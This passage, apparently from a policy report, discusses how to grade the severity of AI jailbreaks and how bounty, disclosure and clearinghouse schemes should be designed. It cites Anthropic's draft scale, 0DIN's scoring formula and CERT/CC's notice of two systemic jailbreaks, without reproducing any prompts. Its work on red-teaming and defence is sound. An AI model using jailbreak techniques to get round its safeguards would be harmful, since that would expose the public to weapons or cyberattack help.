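For other findings, a rater may use discretion to raise the calculated level but never to lower it. Anthropic's reasons for raising a level include a single output that is dangerous enough on its own, a weakness with no quick fix, and a jailbreak that becomes much worse when combined with another. The rule stops a lab from lowering an embarrassing level after calculating it, but the lab can still give low scores on the axes in the first place.

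Adding the scores can also hide differences in severity. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on everything else has the same total as one that scores 1 on every axis, so both start at the same level. Yet the first could help an expert carry out a severe attack, while the second might be a minor nuisance. Graders can use their discretion to raise a grade that is too low, but not to lower one that is too high.

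Because discoverability counts toward the grade, the same jailbreak scores lower while a trusted finder keeps it secret and higher once someone posts it. That is reasonable as a measure of immediate danger, but it gives labs an incentive to lower the grade by getting finders to sign NDAs. It also gives finders an incentive to leak the technique if their reward depends on the grade. Publishing the scores for all four axes would at least let readers see how much discoverability affected the grade.

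### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a component that many Java programs use to keep records. An attacker could take control of a server by getting it to record a specially written line of text. Anthropic describes three hypothetical scenarios in which a jailbreak gets a model to find the flaw.

Two of the scenarios are set in December 2021, and Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could find Log4Shell then, so the capability gain is high. A technique that finds only this flaw scores 0 for breadth. If it also takes many skilled attempts and the finder has told only the lab, it scores low for ease and 0 for discoverability. The total could then come almost entirely from capability gain, even though the output would let an attacker into a vast number of servers. Anthropic's discretion rule covers this case by allowing a higher level for a new, hard-to-find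 critical flaw in widely used software.

In the third scenario, the jailbreak happens today, so the capability gain is zero and the finding is rated CJS-0. Log4Shell's CVSS severity score, by contrast, has stayed at the maximum of 10 even as scanners became able to detect the flaw, because the score describes what the flaw allows on an unpatched server.

The zero rule depends heavily on good testing. If a finder demonstrates a powerful technique only on well-known flaws, the capability gain will appear to be zero, and scoring will stop before anyone considers the technique's other uses. It is unclear from Anthropic's draft whether a rater could use discretion to raise such a finding above CJS-0.

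### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own CVSS-style rating system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). These criteria closely match Anthropic's first three axes. Ferreira's headline doesn't mention discoverability, but that is too little evidence to conclude that the Forum left it out.

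Four of the Forum's six members were already working on Anthropic's draft, so the similarity is not independent support for Anthropic's approach. The proposal could still help spread a common scale, since OpenAI and Meta are also members. A government official could then compare a "high" jailbreak at one lab with one at another, if both labs tested and scored them the same way.

### 0DIN's score

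Mozilla's 0DIN needs a quick way to rank the jailbreaks that finders offer it. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* gives each one a score from 0 to 10:

score = 10 × (0.25 × companies + 0.15 × models + 0.30 × subjects + 0.30 × quality).

The first three terms are the shares of the tested companies, models and forbidden subjects on which the jailbreak works. Quality is the average score of the answers. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that works on three of five companies, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with answers averaging 80%, scores 6.95.

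0DIN uses five standard tests to measure quality, mostly by looking for details that a correct answer would contain. Four concern illegal drugs or weapons, and a submission needs at least 70% on them to qualify for a bounty. The fifth requires a model to reproduce at least 80% of a copyrighted passage from the first Harry Potter book. In one of the drug tests, 0DIN gives credit for supporting details only in proportion to the essential ones, so an answer can't pass by listing general chemistry.

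0DIN publishes its scoring software, so two people who score the same answers should get the same result, whereas Anthropic's scale requires judgement about capability gain. However, finders can tune their techniques to the published tests, and 0DIN's formula doesn't measure capability gain. A jailbreak that works on every company, model and subject and gets 70% for quality would score 9.1, even if it reveals only what a good library already contains. A jailbreak that works on one of 15 models, from one of six companies, and produces a perfect answer on a single dangerous subject would score about 3.5, because 0DIN sets the subject term to zero if a technique doesn't work on other subjects. On Anthropic's scale, the first would be CJS-0 if its results concerned hacking, and the second could rank much higher.

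JEF scores suit 0DIN's scanner business, where a technique that works widely is worth more. A high score is not evidence that a jailbreak would help someone carry out an attack.

### What CVSS has shown

CVSS, introduced in 2005, rates software flaws from 0 to 10. A rater picks from fixed options, such as whether an attacker needs a password, and a formula turns the choices into a score. Even so, raters often disagree. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder et al., 2023) surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they scored some of the most common kinds of flaw inconsistently. In a follow-up with 59 participants, 68% gave the same flaws different severity ratings than they had the first time. Jailbreak raters will probably disagree more, because it is harder to judge how much a model's answer helps an expert than whether an attack needs a password.

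A rater's employer may also benefit from a higher or lower score. In 2023 the security company VulnCheck examined about 25,000 flaws that had two CVSS scores, one from the US National Vulnerability Database and the other usually from the vendor. The scores differed for about 56% of them. Some vendors may have played down their own flaws, but ordinary disagreement between raters could explain much of the difference.

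The maker is sometimes right to dispute a score. In 2023 the same database scored an old curl bug 9.8 out of 10, although the bug could do little more than make the program wait the wrong length of time before retrying a download. Daniel Stenberg, curl's maker, objected publicly, and the score fell to 3.3. Anthropic's rule against lowering a level would have made that correction harder if a lab had treated the first score as final. The rule works only if someone can rescore an individual axis when new evidence shows that its score was wrong.

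People have more reason to push a score up or down when it triggers a duty. For years, US federal agencies had to fix security flaws by deadlines that depended on their CVSS scores. If governments required a suspension or a report for jailbreaks rated CJS-3, a lab would have a strong reason to rate its own jailbreaks CJS-2, and a rival would have a reason to argue that they were CJS-3.

The largest problem with CVSS has been the gap between how bad a flaw could be and whether attackers use it. Jacobs and colleagues found in *Improving Vulnerability Remediation Through Better Exploit Prediction* (2020) that attackers had exploited only about 5% of the flaws published over roughly a decade. Allodi and Massacci concluded in a 2014 study that fixing flaws because of a high CVSS score was no better than picking them at random. Suppose a company has 1,000 flaws, attackers will use 50 of them, and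 the company has time to fix 100. Picking at random would catch about five of the 50.

Security teams responded by adding other information. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw within the next 30 days. Resilient Cyber reports that EPSS can give companies the same protection as a CVSS-based strategy with an eighth of the work. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has replaced CVSS-based deadlines with a decision process that considers factors such as whether attackers are already exploiting a flaw.

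A jailbreak scale could have the same gap, because ease of weaponization and discoverability describe how easily attackers could use a technique, not how many do. Labs can fill this gap more easily than software vendors because they can search their own records for accounts that used a known technique. If labs published even a rough count alongside the CJS level, governments could tell whether a high-severity jailbreak was a laboratory result or part of a real campaign. This approach would not work for open-weight models, and a lab could miss users who had disguised the technique.

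The same jailbreak can also be more dangerous in one product than another. Resilient Cyber contrasts a customer service chatbot with an agent that can change a company's live computer systems. A lab can grade the technique, but the company that deploys the agent has to judge what the agent could do with its access. The article's writer expects most companies to skip that work, as they did with CVSS.

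### Labs as their own graders

Labs will probably do most of the grading at first, because they receive the reports and control the models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe how labs already dispute the severity of outside testers' findings. Disagreement alone does not show who is wrong, since testers have their own reasons to rate a jailbreak highly.

Self-grading is a measurement problem as well as a conflict of interest. A rater's score combines the true severity, random error and bias. If nine employees grade a jailbreak separately and the lab averages their scores, the random error falls to about a third of a single rater's. But averaging doesn't reduce a bias towards low scores that they all share. Adding internal reviewers can therefore make a biased grade look more reliable without making it more accurate.

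An outside grader can estimate the lab's bias by rescoring a random sample of reports without seeing the lab's scores. Suppose the lab's levels for 30 findings average 1.4 and the outsider's average 2.1. If the differences for individual findings have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is about 0.18, so chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of 0.7. The sample has to include reports that the lab dismissed as CJS-0, or the outsider may never see the most serious errors. The gap could also come from the outsider's bias, so a second grader with different customers would help.

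In the labs' defence, they have the best evidence, because they can test a jailbreak on the exact model it affects and search for misuse. They can also respond within hours. A lab that publishes its score for each axis, with reasons, gives critics something more specific to challenge than a press statement calling the jailbreak "minor". Outside graders and a right of appeal could further limit bias in the labs' grading.

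Resilient Cyber argues that a group with broader membership should own the scale, and favours the security non-profit OWASP. OWASP is already developing AIVSS, a severity score for AI flaws in general. The article's writer discloses being a founding member of that project. People from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are also founding members, so the move would reduce the labs' influence over the scale without removing it.

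### A baseline that keeps moving

A jailbreak's capability gain falls as freely available tools improve. Suppose each new open-weight model is 5% more capable than the last, and labs always compare jailbreaks with the newest one. Each gain may look small, but after ten releases an attacker has tools about 63% more capable than at the start, so the total danger could grow even if every grade is accurate.

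A careless lab could also lower the severity grades given to jailbreaks of other labs' models. If one company's model gives attackers dangerous help after an easy jailbreak, a rival can say that a jailbreak of its own model adds nothing new. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question that might benefit from common industry practice.

Anthropic would reply that a severity grade should help people decide what to fix. Blocking a technique does little good if attackers can get the same result elsewhere, and it can hurt defenders. Anthropic applies the same reasoning to Fable 5's classifiers. It aims to block the discovery of flaws that other widely available models can't find, but considers it beneficial to let Fable 5 find and repair the rest. Fable 5 should therefore be allowed to find more as those other models improve.

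That is a good reason to set priorities using current tools, but the longer trend matters too. Labs could report a second score against a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in January 2026. The score against current tools would show whether fixing one jailbreak would help, and the score against the baseline would show how much attackers' abilities had grown. Testers would have to keep the old tools running, which would add to the cost of every check.

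### Why biology may need another scale

Anthropic proposed its scale only for cyber jailbreaks, and parts of it would fit biology badly. The scale gives its highest capability score to a jailbreak that produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts. In biology, one of the main fears is that a model will help non-experts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) warns that AI could lower the barriers to creating both known and new biological threats. A jailbreak that helped an amateur recreate a known threat might score low on Anthropic's scale because experts could already do it.

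Breadth would also be a misleading measure for biological jailbreaks. A hacking technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0 for breadth, which makes sense when defenders can patch that vulnerability. But nobody can quickly protect the human population against a new disease, so a jailbreak that helped with only one pathogen could still be catastrophic. Ease of weaponization would leave out most of the difficulty of a biological attack, which requires materials and laboratory skill as well as a working prompt.

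Instructions for a biological weapon are harder to test than a cyberattack script. A checker can run the script against an isolated computer to see whether it works, but can't safely or legally build a biological weapon to test the instructions. Experts would have to judge them on paper, or researchers could measure whether a model helps volunteers with harmless laboratory tasks that need similar skills.

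Separate scoring rules for biology could answer these objections while keeping the same five levels. The capability score could depend on how many more people a jailbreak enables to carry out an attack. If a jailbreak raised the number of capable people from 1,000 to 50,000, the danger would grow greatly even though the original 1,000 experts gained nothing. Nobody can count these people precisely, so a biological grade would need a wide margin of error.

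## How should labs design rewards and disclosure rules?

A severity grade matters to a finder mainly because money and credit depend on it. Leaving conscience aside, a finder who already has a working jailbreak will report it when

chance of acceptance × reward + value of credit > value of the best alternative.

A finder's best alternative to reporting a jailbreak to the lab might be announcing it publicly, selling it, or saving it for a later contest. Many finders would report a dangerous jailbreak without payment, just as people kept sending curl good reports after it stopped paying. A programme has to persuade the rest to report. Labs tend to advertise the reward, but the programme's other terms may be cheaper to change.

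### How secret grading shrinks a $50,000 prize

Suppose a finder has a universal biology jailbreak and expects that announcing it, without revealing the prompt, would bring in $20,000 of consulting work. The lab offers $50,000 but keeps its grading criteria secret, and its NDA prohibits any public credit. The finder guesses that the lab has a 30% chance of accepting the report. Reporting has an expected value of $15,000, so the finder announces the jailbreak instead. The table shows how changing one part of the programme at a time would alter that decision. All the numbers are illustrative.

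| Programme | What the finder expects | Value of reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Secret grading rules | 30% chance of $50,000 | $15,000 |
| Published rubric | 50% chance of $50,000 | $25,000 |
| Independent appeal | 44% chance of $50,000 | $22,000 |
| Partial payment | 30% chance of $50,000, 60% chance of $10,000 | $21,000 |
| Secret rules, larger prize | 30% chance of $70,000 | $21,000 |

A published rubric helps because the finder can check the jailbreak against it before submitting, and in this example the jailbreak seems to qualify. The appeal figure assumes an independent expert would overturn a fifth of the lab's rejections. Any of these changes would persuade the finder to report. If the lab kept its rules secret, it would have to raise the prize to about $67,000 to do the same.

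A rubric will also discourage people from submitting jailbreaks that clearly fall short. That saves reviewers' time, but the lab loses partial finds it could have used, which is a good reason to combine a rubric with partial payment. In biology, a very detailed rubric might also show attackers which answers are worth having. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for enough detail that a specialist could tell whether a submission meets the criteria. A rubric can do that without including the lab's test questions.

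They also want to let finders appeal to an independent expert. If the lab overrules the expert, its leadership should sign off on the decision, and the lab should include the overruling in its published statistics. Appeals cost money, and a finder with a weak case loses nothing by trying, so a lab might charge a small fee and refund it unless the appeal is frivolous.

Another inexpensive change is to release finders from the NDA when the lab rejects their reports. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, users of the forum Hacker News complained that people who signed up for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty had no recourse after a rejection. If an announcement after a rejection were still worth $12,000 in the example, reporting would be worth 0.3 × $50,000 + 0.7 × $12,000, or $23,400. A lab has little reason to forbid a general description of a jailbreak it considers too minor to pay for. The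 exception is a rejected report that duplicates an earlier one about a serious jailbreak the lab has not yet fixed.

### Severity or first success

Paying by verified severity encourages finders to look for the jailbreaks that would do the most harm, and to keep looking after someone else has succeeded. The best evidence comes from ordinary software, where Google received more top-tier bugs after it raised its highest rewards in 2024. The main drawback is that finders will push for higher severity ratings, and the lab will need experts to settle the disputes. The lab also can't predict its total bill.

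Paying only for the first success limits the lab's spending, which suits a short contest, but it also gives finders a reason to hide partial results from the lab and from one another. In its 2025 public challenge, Anthropic paid out more than the two prizes it had advertised, which suggests that later successes are worth paying for too. Paying by severity suits a permanent programme better, provided that someone other than the lab can check the severity grade.

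A lab that uses Anthropic's draft severity scale should base rewards on capability gain and breadth, which a leak does not change, and leave out discoverability.

### Whether to pay for duplicates

Refusing to pay for duplicates encourages people to report findings quickly instead of saving them up, but it also makes searching a product that many others are searching unprofitable on average. In the earlier software example, paying $1,000 for a duplicate would raise the finder's expected reward from $750 to $900, enough to cover the $800 cost of the search.

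Duplicates are also useful to the lab, because they show how easily attackers might find the same thing. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. The same method gives a rough estimate of how many jailbreaks exist:

total = (number found by group A × number found by group B) ÷ number found by both.

If one group finds 20 distinct techniques, another finds 15, and five appear on both lists, the estimated total is 60. The groups have found 30 between them, so about 30 remain. If 12 appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 25, and only about two would remain. The true total is probably higher in both cases, since both groups will tend to find the easy techniques.

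If a lab pays for duplicate reports, a finder may pass a jailbreak to friends, who then report it for extra money. The lab can limit this by paying only a small share of the reward for duplicates, and only for those that arrive before the fix. It also needs a good test of whether two techniques are the same. Even small payments could attract hundreds of variations for a model as easy to break as Gemini 3.1 Pro was in FAR.AI's tests. There seems to be no published experiment on paying for duplicate jailbreaks, so a lab should start with a trial.

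### Paying for time

A tester who earns the same whatever the result has no reason to exaggerate a jailbreak and can spend time recording failures properly without losing income. Fixed pay need not cost more than a prize. In the earlier example of OpenAI's challenge, 20 finders had a combined 40% chance of winning $50,000, so the prize would cost the lab $20,000 on average. Paying the same 20 people $40 an hour for 25 hours each would also cost $20,000, but it would shift the risk of finding nothing from the finders to the lab.

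Skilled testers charge more than $40 an hour, and some people would do little work if their pay were guaranteed. A lab would therefore have to choose its testers carefully. This favours people it already knows, who may hope for another contract. There is little evidence on whether paying for time produces better findings than paying bounties.

Over 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter about outsiders who work inside labs to assess risks. The signatories want these evaluators to refuse any payment that depends on their findings. A jailbreak bounty is such a payment. It is acceptable for someone who looks for weaknesses that others will then check, but not for the person who grades a weakness or certifies that a model is safe. A sensible lab would pay testers for their time when it wants to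 know how strong its safeguards are, and offer bounties to catch what those testers missed.

### Evidence before publicity

A lab can't stop a finder outside its programme from announcing a jailbreak, but it could promise to publicly confirm or dispute any claim within two weeks if the finder supplies the model version, the number of questions and attempts, the grading method, and the success rate without the jailbreak. Journalists and conference organisers could ask for the same details. A finder who wanted to be believed would then have a reason to test the technique properly, and a vague claim would look weaker beside a confirmed result.

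Testing takes time, though, and a small firm that waits may lose its audience to a less careful rival. A lab could also dispute every claim out of habit. And if criminals are already using a jailbreak, nobody should have to finish a large study before warning people.

The evidence for this rule is indirect. Maintainers accepted most of the AI-discovered software bugs that Liu and colleagues submitted with verifiable proof, a much higher share than usual. NeuralTrust's larger automated test of its Echo Chamber jailbreak produced far lower success rates than the company first announced. Requiring proof forces finders to run tests that might show they are wrong, though it doesn't guarantee honesty.

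### Limiting noise

Deposits like Cantina's discourage people from submitting reports they haven't checked. Refunds for honest mistakes matter even more for jailbreaks than for software bugs, because finders can easily misjudge how severe a jailbreak is. Even a refundable deposit will put off some students and people who can't easily send money abroad.

Rules based on a finder's track record are easier to run but shut out talented newcomers. Both approaches also make it hard to report anonymously, which some finders want to do because their tests broke the lab's usage policy. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that only three of 12 prominent systems for reporting AI flaws allowed anonymous reports.

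Labs can screen out false reports more easily than most software companies can. A lab can automatically run a submitted prompt on private questions and pass the report to a person only if the model answers enough of them, much as 0DIN does with its standard tests. This would stop most invented jailbreaks with little effort. It works less well for techniques that need a person to guide a long conversation, so the lab would need another way to review those. The lab should also limit how often each person can submit, or attackers could use the filter to find out which of their prompts work. It makes sense to try this before requiring deposits or a track record, because there is evidence that strict rules can drive away skilled finders.

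### What the NDA should cover

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose NDAs that cover only full prompts and harmful answers. People who find a jailbreak could describe their work in general terms once the lab had fixed the problem or a reasonable period had passed. They could also tell governments and any other lab whose models the jailbreak affects.

Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, adopted a *Responsible Disclosure Policy* in August 2026 that puts most of these ideas into practice. It treats universal jailbreaks, and weaknesses that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, much like ordinary security flaws. Transluce generally tells the affected lab first and publishes within 60 days, unless the lab is making a real effort to fix the problem and both sides agree to wait. It may also warn other labs if the technique is likely to work on their models.

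An embargo of about 60 days seems reasonable for a general description of an attack. That falls between CERT/CC's 45 days and Project Zero's 90. A lab can add a filter to its own servers within hours, but it may need weeks to retrain a model or to check that the filter doesn't block too many harmless requests. The same reasoning doesn't support releasing the prompt itself after 60 days if it still produces weapons advice from an open-weight model.

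Transluce makes exceptions for such cases and may withhold details that would mostly help attackers. It also withholds some of its attack prompts so it can later test whether a lab has fixed the whole weakness or only the examples it received. For less clear-cut problems, such as a chatbot that flatters its users, Transluce decides case by case whether to give the lab any notice. Publicizing such a flaw may help people choose a safer product without helping attackers.

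A more debatable exception allows Transluce to give no advance notice to a lab that offers no safe harbour or has a pattern of retaliating against researchers. This gives labs a reason to adopt a safe harbour, but if Transluce published a dangerous jailbreak without notice, the public would bear the risk. Warning such a lab through an intermediary would be better.

Transluce also accepts that a binding NDA may override its policy, in which case it promises only to follow the policy's spirit. An outside tester with good rules can't fix this alone, so the lab has to write the exceptions into its contract.

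Letting finders warn other labs adds risk, because any recipient might leak the prompt. If each has a 1% chance of leaking it before the fix, sharing it with five labs gives about a 5% chance of a leak, and sharing it with 40 gives about 33%. This is a good reason to send the prompt only to labs whose models it affects.

### Publishing counts without misleading people

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the public to see how many jailbreaks people find in each model, how severe they are and how long they take to fix. These figures would help customers compare labs, but they would need careful presentation, because a lab with a generous, well-known bounty will receive more reports than one that ignores them. If journalists rank labs by the number of jailbreaks, the generous lab will look worse and may stop asking for reports.

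Repair times can mislead too. Suppose a lab fixes eight jailbreaks in five days each and leaves two open for 200 days. It could truthfully report an average repair time of five days by averaging only completed repairs. A fair report would add that 20% of the jailbreaks were still open. It would also include how many reports the lab received and rejected, how long finders waited for a reply, and how many rejections were reversed on appeal. For a small programme, annual figures would be better than monthly ones, because monthly figures might help people work out who submitted each report.

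### CERT/CC's notice to seven labs

Jailbreaks have gone through coordinated disclosure before. In April 2025, the CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) publicly credited two finders. Almost the same wording worked on models from several labs. The notice lists eight affected services for one jailbreak and seven for the other, and describes both in general terms.

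CERT/CC notified five of the labs on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X, which it lists as the maker of Grok, on 8 April. It published its notice on 25 April, so the first five labs had 50 days' warning and X had 17. The notice lists Microsoft's Copilot among the affected services but includes no date for notifying Microsoft.

The notice includes a reply only from DeepSeek, which called the problem a traditional jailbreak, not a flaw in the system's architecture, and promised to keep improving its safeguards. The entries for the other six labs record no statement. This seems to conflict with a passage elsewhere in the notice that "various affected vendors" had provided statements and changed their services, and it leaves readers unable to tell which labs fixed what.

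The CERT Coordination Center rated the jailbreaks as "low severity on their own" but added that the risk was greater because they affected so many systems. It gave no success rates and no comparison with what attackers could already do, so the rating is hard to check. Still, reporting through one organisation let two outsiders reach seven labs and informed the public within two months, whereas an NDA-bound bounty or a post on X would not have done both.

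### Three plans for a shared system

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive jailbreak reports, grade them and pass them to every affected lab. CNAS proposes that the US government do much of this through CAISI and the NSA. Longpre and colleagues have built FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends one report to many recipients and leaves the response to them. The table compares the three approaches.

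| | Independent clearinghouse | Government process | FLARE-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | A new organisation | CAISI and the NSA | Recipients the finder chooses |
| Who judges severity | The organisation, with outside specialists | CAISI and the NSA | Each recipient |
| Who controls publication | The organisation, under a limited embargo | CAISI and the NSA | The finder, subject to recipients' terms |
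| Who pays finders | Participating labs | Not covered | Nobody, unless a recipient has a bounty |
| Central store of reports | Yes | Probably | No |

CNAS's plan is best suited to an emergency like the one over Claude Fable 5. Officials would reproduce the attack, try variants of it and test it on other companies' models before deciding what to do. They would grade the attack on how many kinds of request it works for, how dangerous the answers are, how many people could obtain it, and whether it works only on single questions or also on long tasks that a model carries out alone. The response could range from a patch to identity checks or, in the worst case, a shutdown. CNAS also suggests monthly meetings with labs to track whether attackers or defenders are ahead.

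The main problem with CNAS's plan is that officials would control publication. They would authorise disclosure in whatever way minimised the security risk, with no fixed deadline. The NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems, so it might prefer to keep some jailbreaks secret. After what happened to Fable 5, a lab may also be reluctant to send reports to officials who could take its product offline. A deadline for publishing at least a summary would solve part of the problem.

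An independent clearinghouse would have less power to make a lab act, but labs and finders might trust it more. It could also pay people, which the other two plans leave to someone else. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would require it to verify submitters' identities, notify labs and governments at the same time, and help finders publish under their own names once the embargo ended.

The FLARE-AI reporting tool has the considerable advantage of already existing. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They found that existing forms had between seven and 53 fields, and that researchers often did not know where to send a report. FLARE-AI requires only six fields and shows further questions when they are relevant. Finders can download the finished report and send it themselves, or let the tool send it to labs, security agencies and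 public databases.

Security researchers tried early versions of the form with real flaws they had found, and Longpre and colleagues changed it in response. No evidence yet shows whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports or speeds up repairs. It makes reports easier to send but does not oblige anyone to read them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave see it as a first step towards their clearinghouse, partly because it can feed reports into CERT/CC's existing process. That seems right, and the plans could be combined. Finders could submit reports through FLARE-AI, a clearinghouse could grade them, and the government could step in only for the most serious.

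### Who grades the graders?

An outside grader improves on a lab's own judgement only if the grader is independent. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside testers, has published a standard for independence called AEF-1. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the standard dates from December 2025, and Transluce founded and chairs the forum. AEF-1 includes a checklist covering, for example, who controls the evaluator and which conflicts of interest the evaluator has disclosed. It also requires evaluators to publish a disclosure policy, which is why Transluce has one. METR and SecureBio were also early adopters.

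In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard has serious loopholes. It covers whether staff work for the lab at the time of the evaluation, but not whether they recently left it or are discussing a job there. The scientific journal PNAS asks authors about the previous 48 months. One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic in November 2026 was in talks about a job at the company, yet METR could correctly answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. METR disclosed the talks itself, and Bak-Coleman cites its disclosures.

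Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 forbids the lab under evaluation from controlling the assessor but does not expressly forbid a competitor of that lab from doing so. Anthropic invested in the AI research company Goodfire in 2025, and OpenAI later chose Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not disqualify Goodfire because of it. There is no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire or has influenced its work.

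These criticisms are fair, and most are easy to fix. A clearinghouse could require graders to disclose any work for a lab in the past four years and any current job talks, then keep them away from reports about that lab and its direct rivals. A complete ban on anyone with past ties would be harder to apply in biology, where few people have the expertise and many of them have worked with labs. Fear of losing future access is a deeper problem that disclosure can't solve, though it would help if labs could not choose their own graders.

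### Who would pay, and would labs join?

A clearinghouse would be cheap by the industry's standards. If it paid for 100 full expert checks a year at $15,000 each, gave out 20 rewards of $50,000 each, and employed ten staff at $200,000 each, it would cost $4.5 million a year. Split equally, each of the six labs and technology companies in the Frontier Model Forum would pay $750,000.

It is harder to take the labs' money without giving them control. Philanthropists have filled the funding gap so far, but their support is unpredictable. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that the labs pool money in a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum's founding members contributing first. The labs run the Forum, however, so it should not choose the graders or decide what they publish.

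The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that labs pay fees into a federal clearinghouse, which would accredit private auditors of AI models and assign them to companies. This would prevent labs from choosing lenient auditors or replacing strict ones. The same method would suit appeals over jailbreak grades. But the scheme is voluntary, so a lab that dislikes its auditor might leave. The Federation also warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies more open to political influence, which is a reason to leave the grading to people outside government.

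If the clearinghouse charged labs for each confirmed jailbreak, they would have more reason to improve their safeguards but also to dispute every finding. A flat fee, or one based on revenue, would avoid those disputes. Labs should also commit the money for several years, so that none can threaten to withdraw it after a bad result.

Labs that joined a clearinghouse would get early warning of techniques that work on their competitors' models, and a neutral party to back them up when someone exaggerates a jailbreak. Anthropic would have benefited from that support in June 2026. But the labs would give up control over grading and create a record that might embarrass them or help someone sue them. Each lab might also hope to stay out and still receive free warnings, since a responsible clearinghouse would be unlikely to withhold a biological jailbreak from a lab that hadn't paid.

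Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that each lab publicly promise to join a shared severity framework if its competitors do. Labs could make the same promise about a clearinghouse, so that none would fear being the only one to publish bad news. The clearinghouse could reserve benefits for members, such as shared data for training classifiers. Large customers and governments could add pressure by asking labs whether they are members before buying their models.

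Labs with the weakest safeguards may be the least willing to join. But DeepSeek's reply is the only one in CERT/CC's notice, so labs outside the American industry group won't necessarily ignore a well-organised request.

### A store of working jailbreaks

A clearinghouse that collects every lab's unfixed jailbreaks would be an attractive target for criminals and foreign governments. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this danger, and by default FLARE-AI does not keep reports on its servers. But the recipients do keep them, so if a finder sends a full jailbreak to a dozen organisations, someone could steal it from any of them. For the most dangerous techniques, a finder should send a summary first and share the prompt only through a secure channel.

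Without central records, nobody can publish reliable totals or notice that several finders have reported the same weakness. A clearinghouse could keep the dates, grades and affected models permanently but delete each prompt from its connected systems once the labs have fixed the weakness. If 100 jailbreaks arrive a year and each stays for 60 days, those systems will hold about 16 at a time, compared with 300 after three years if nothing is deleted.

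Deleting the prompts would make it impossible to check whether old techniques work on new models, and some do. The clearinghouse could keep the prompts on computers with no network connection and let a few people test them there against open-weight models. Tests of closed models would have to happen at the labs. Even specialists make mistakes with this kind of isolation, as the open connection at Irregular showed. A new clearinghouse should therefore probably begin with cyber jailbreaks and take on biological ones only after outsiders have tested its security.
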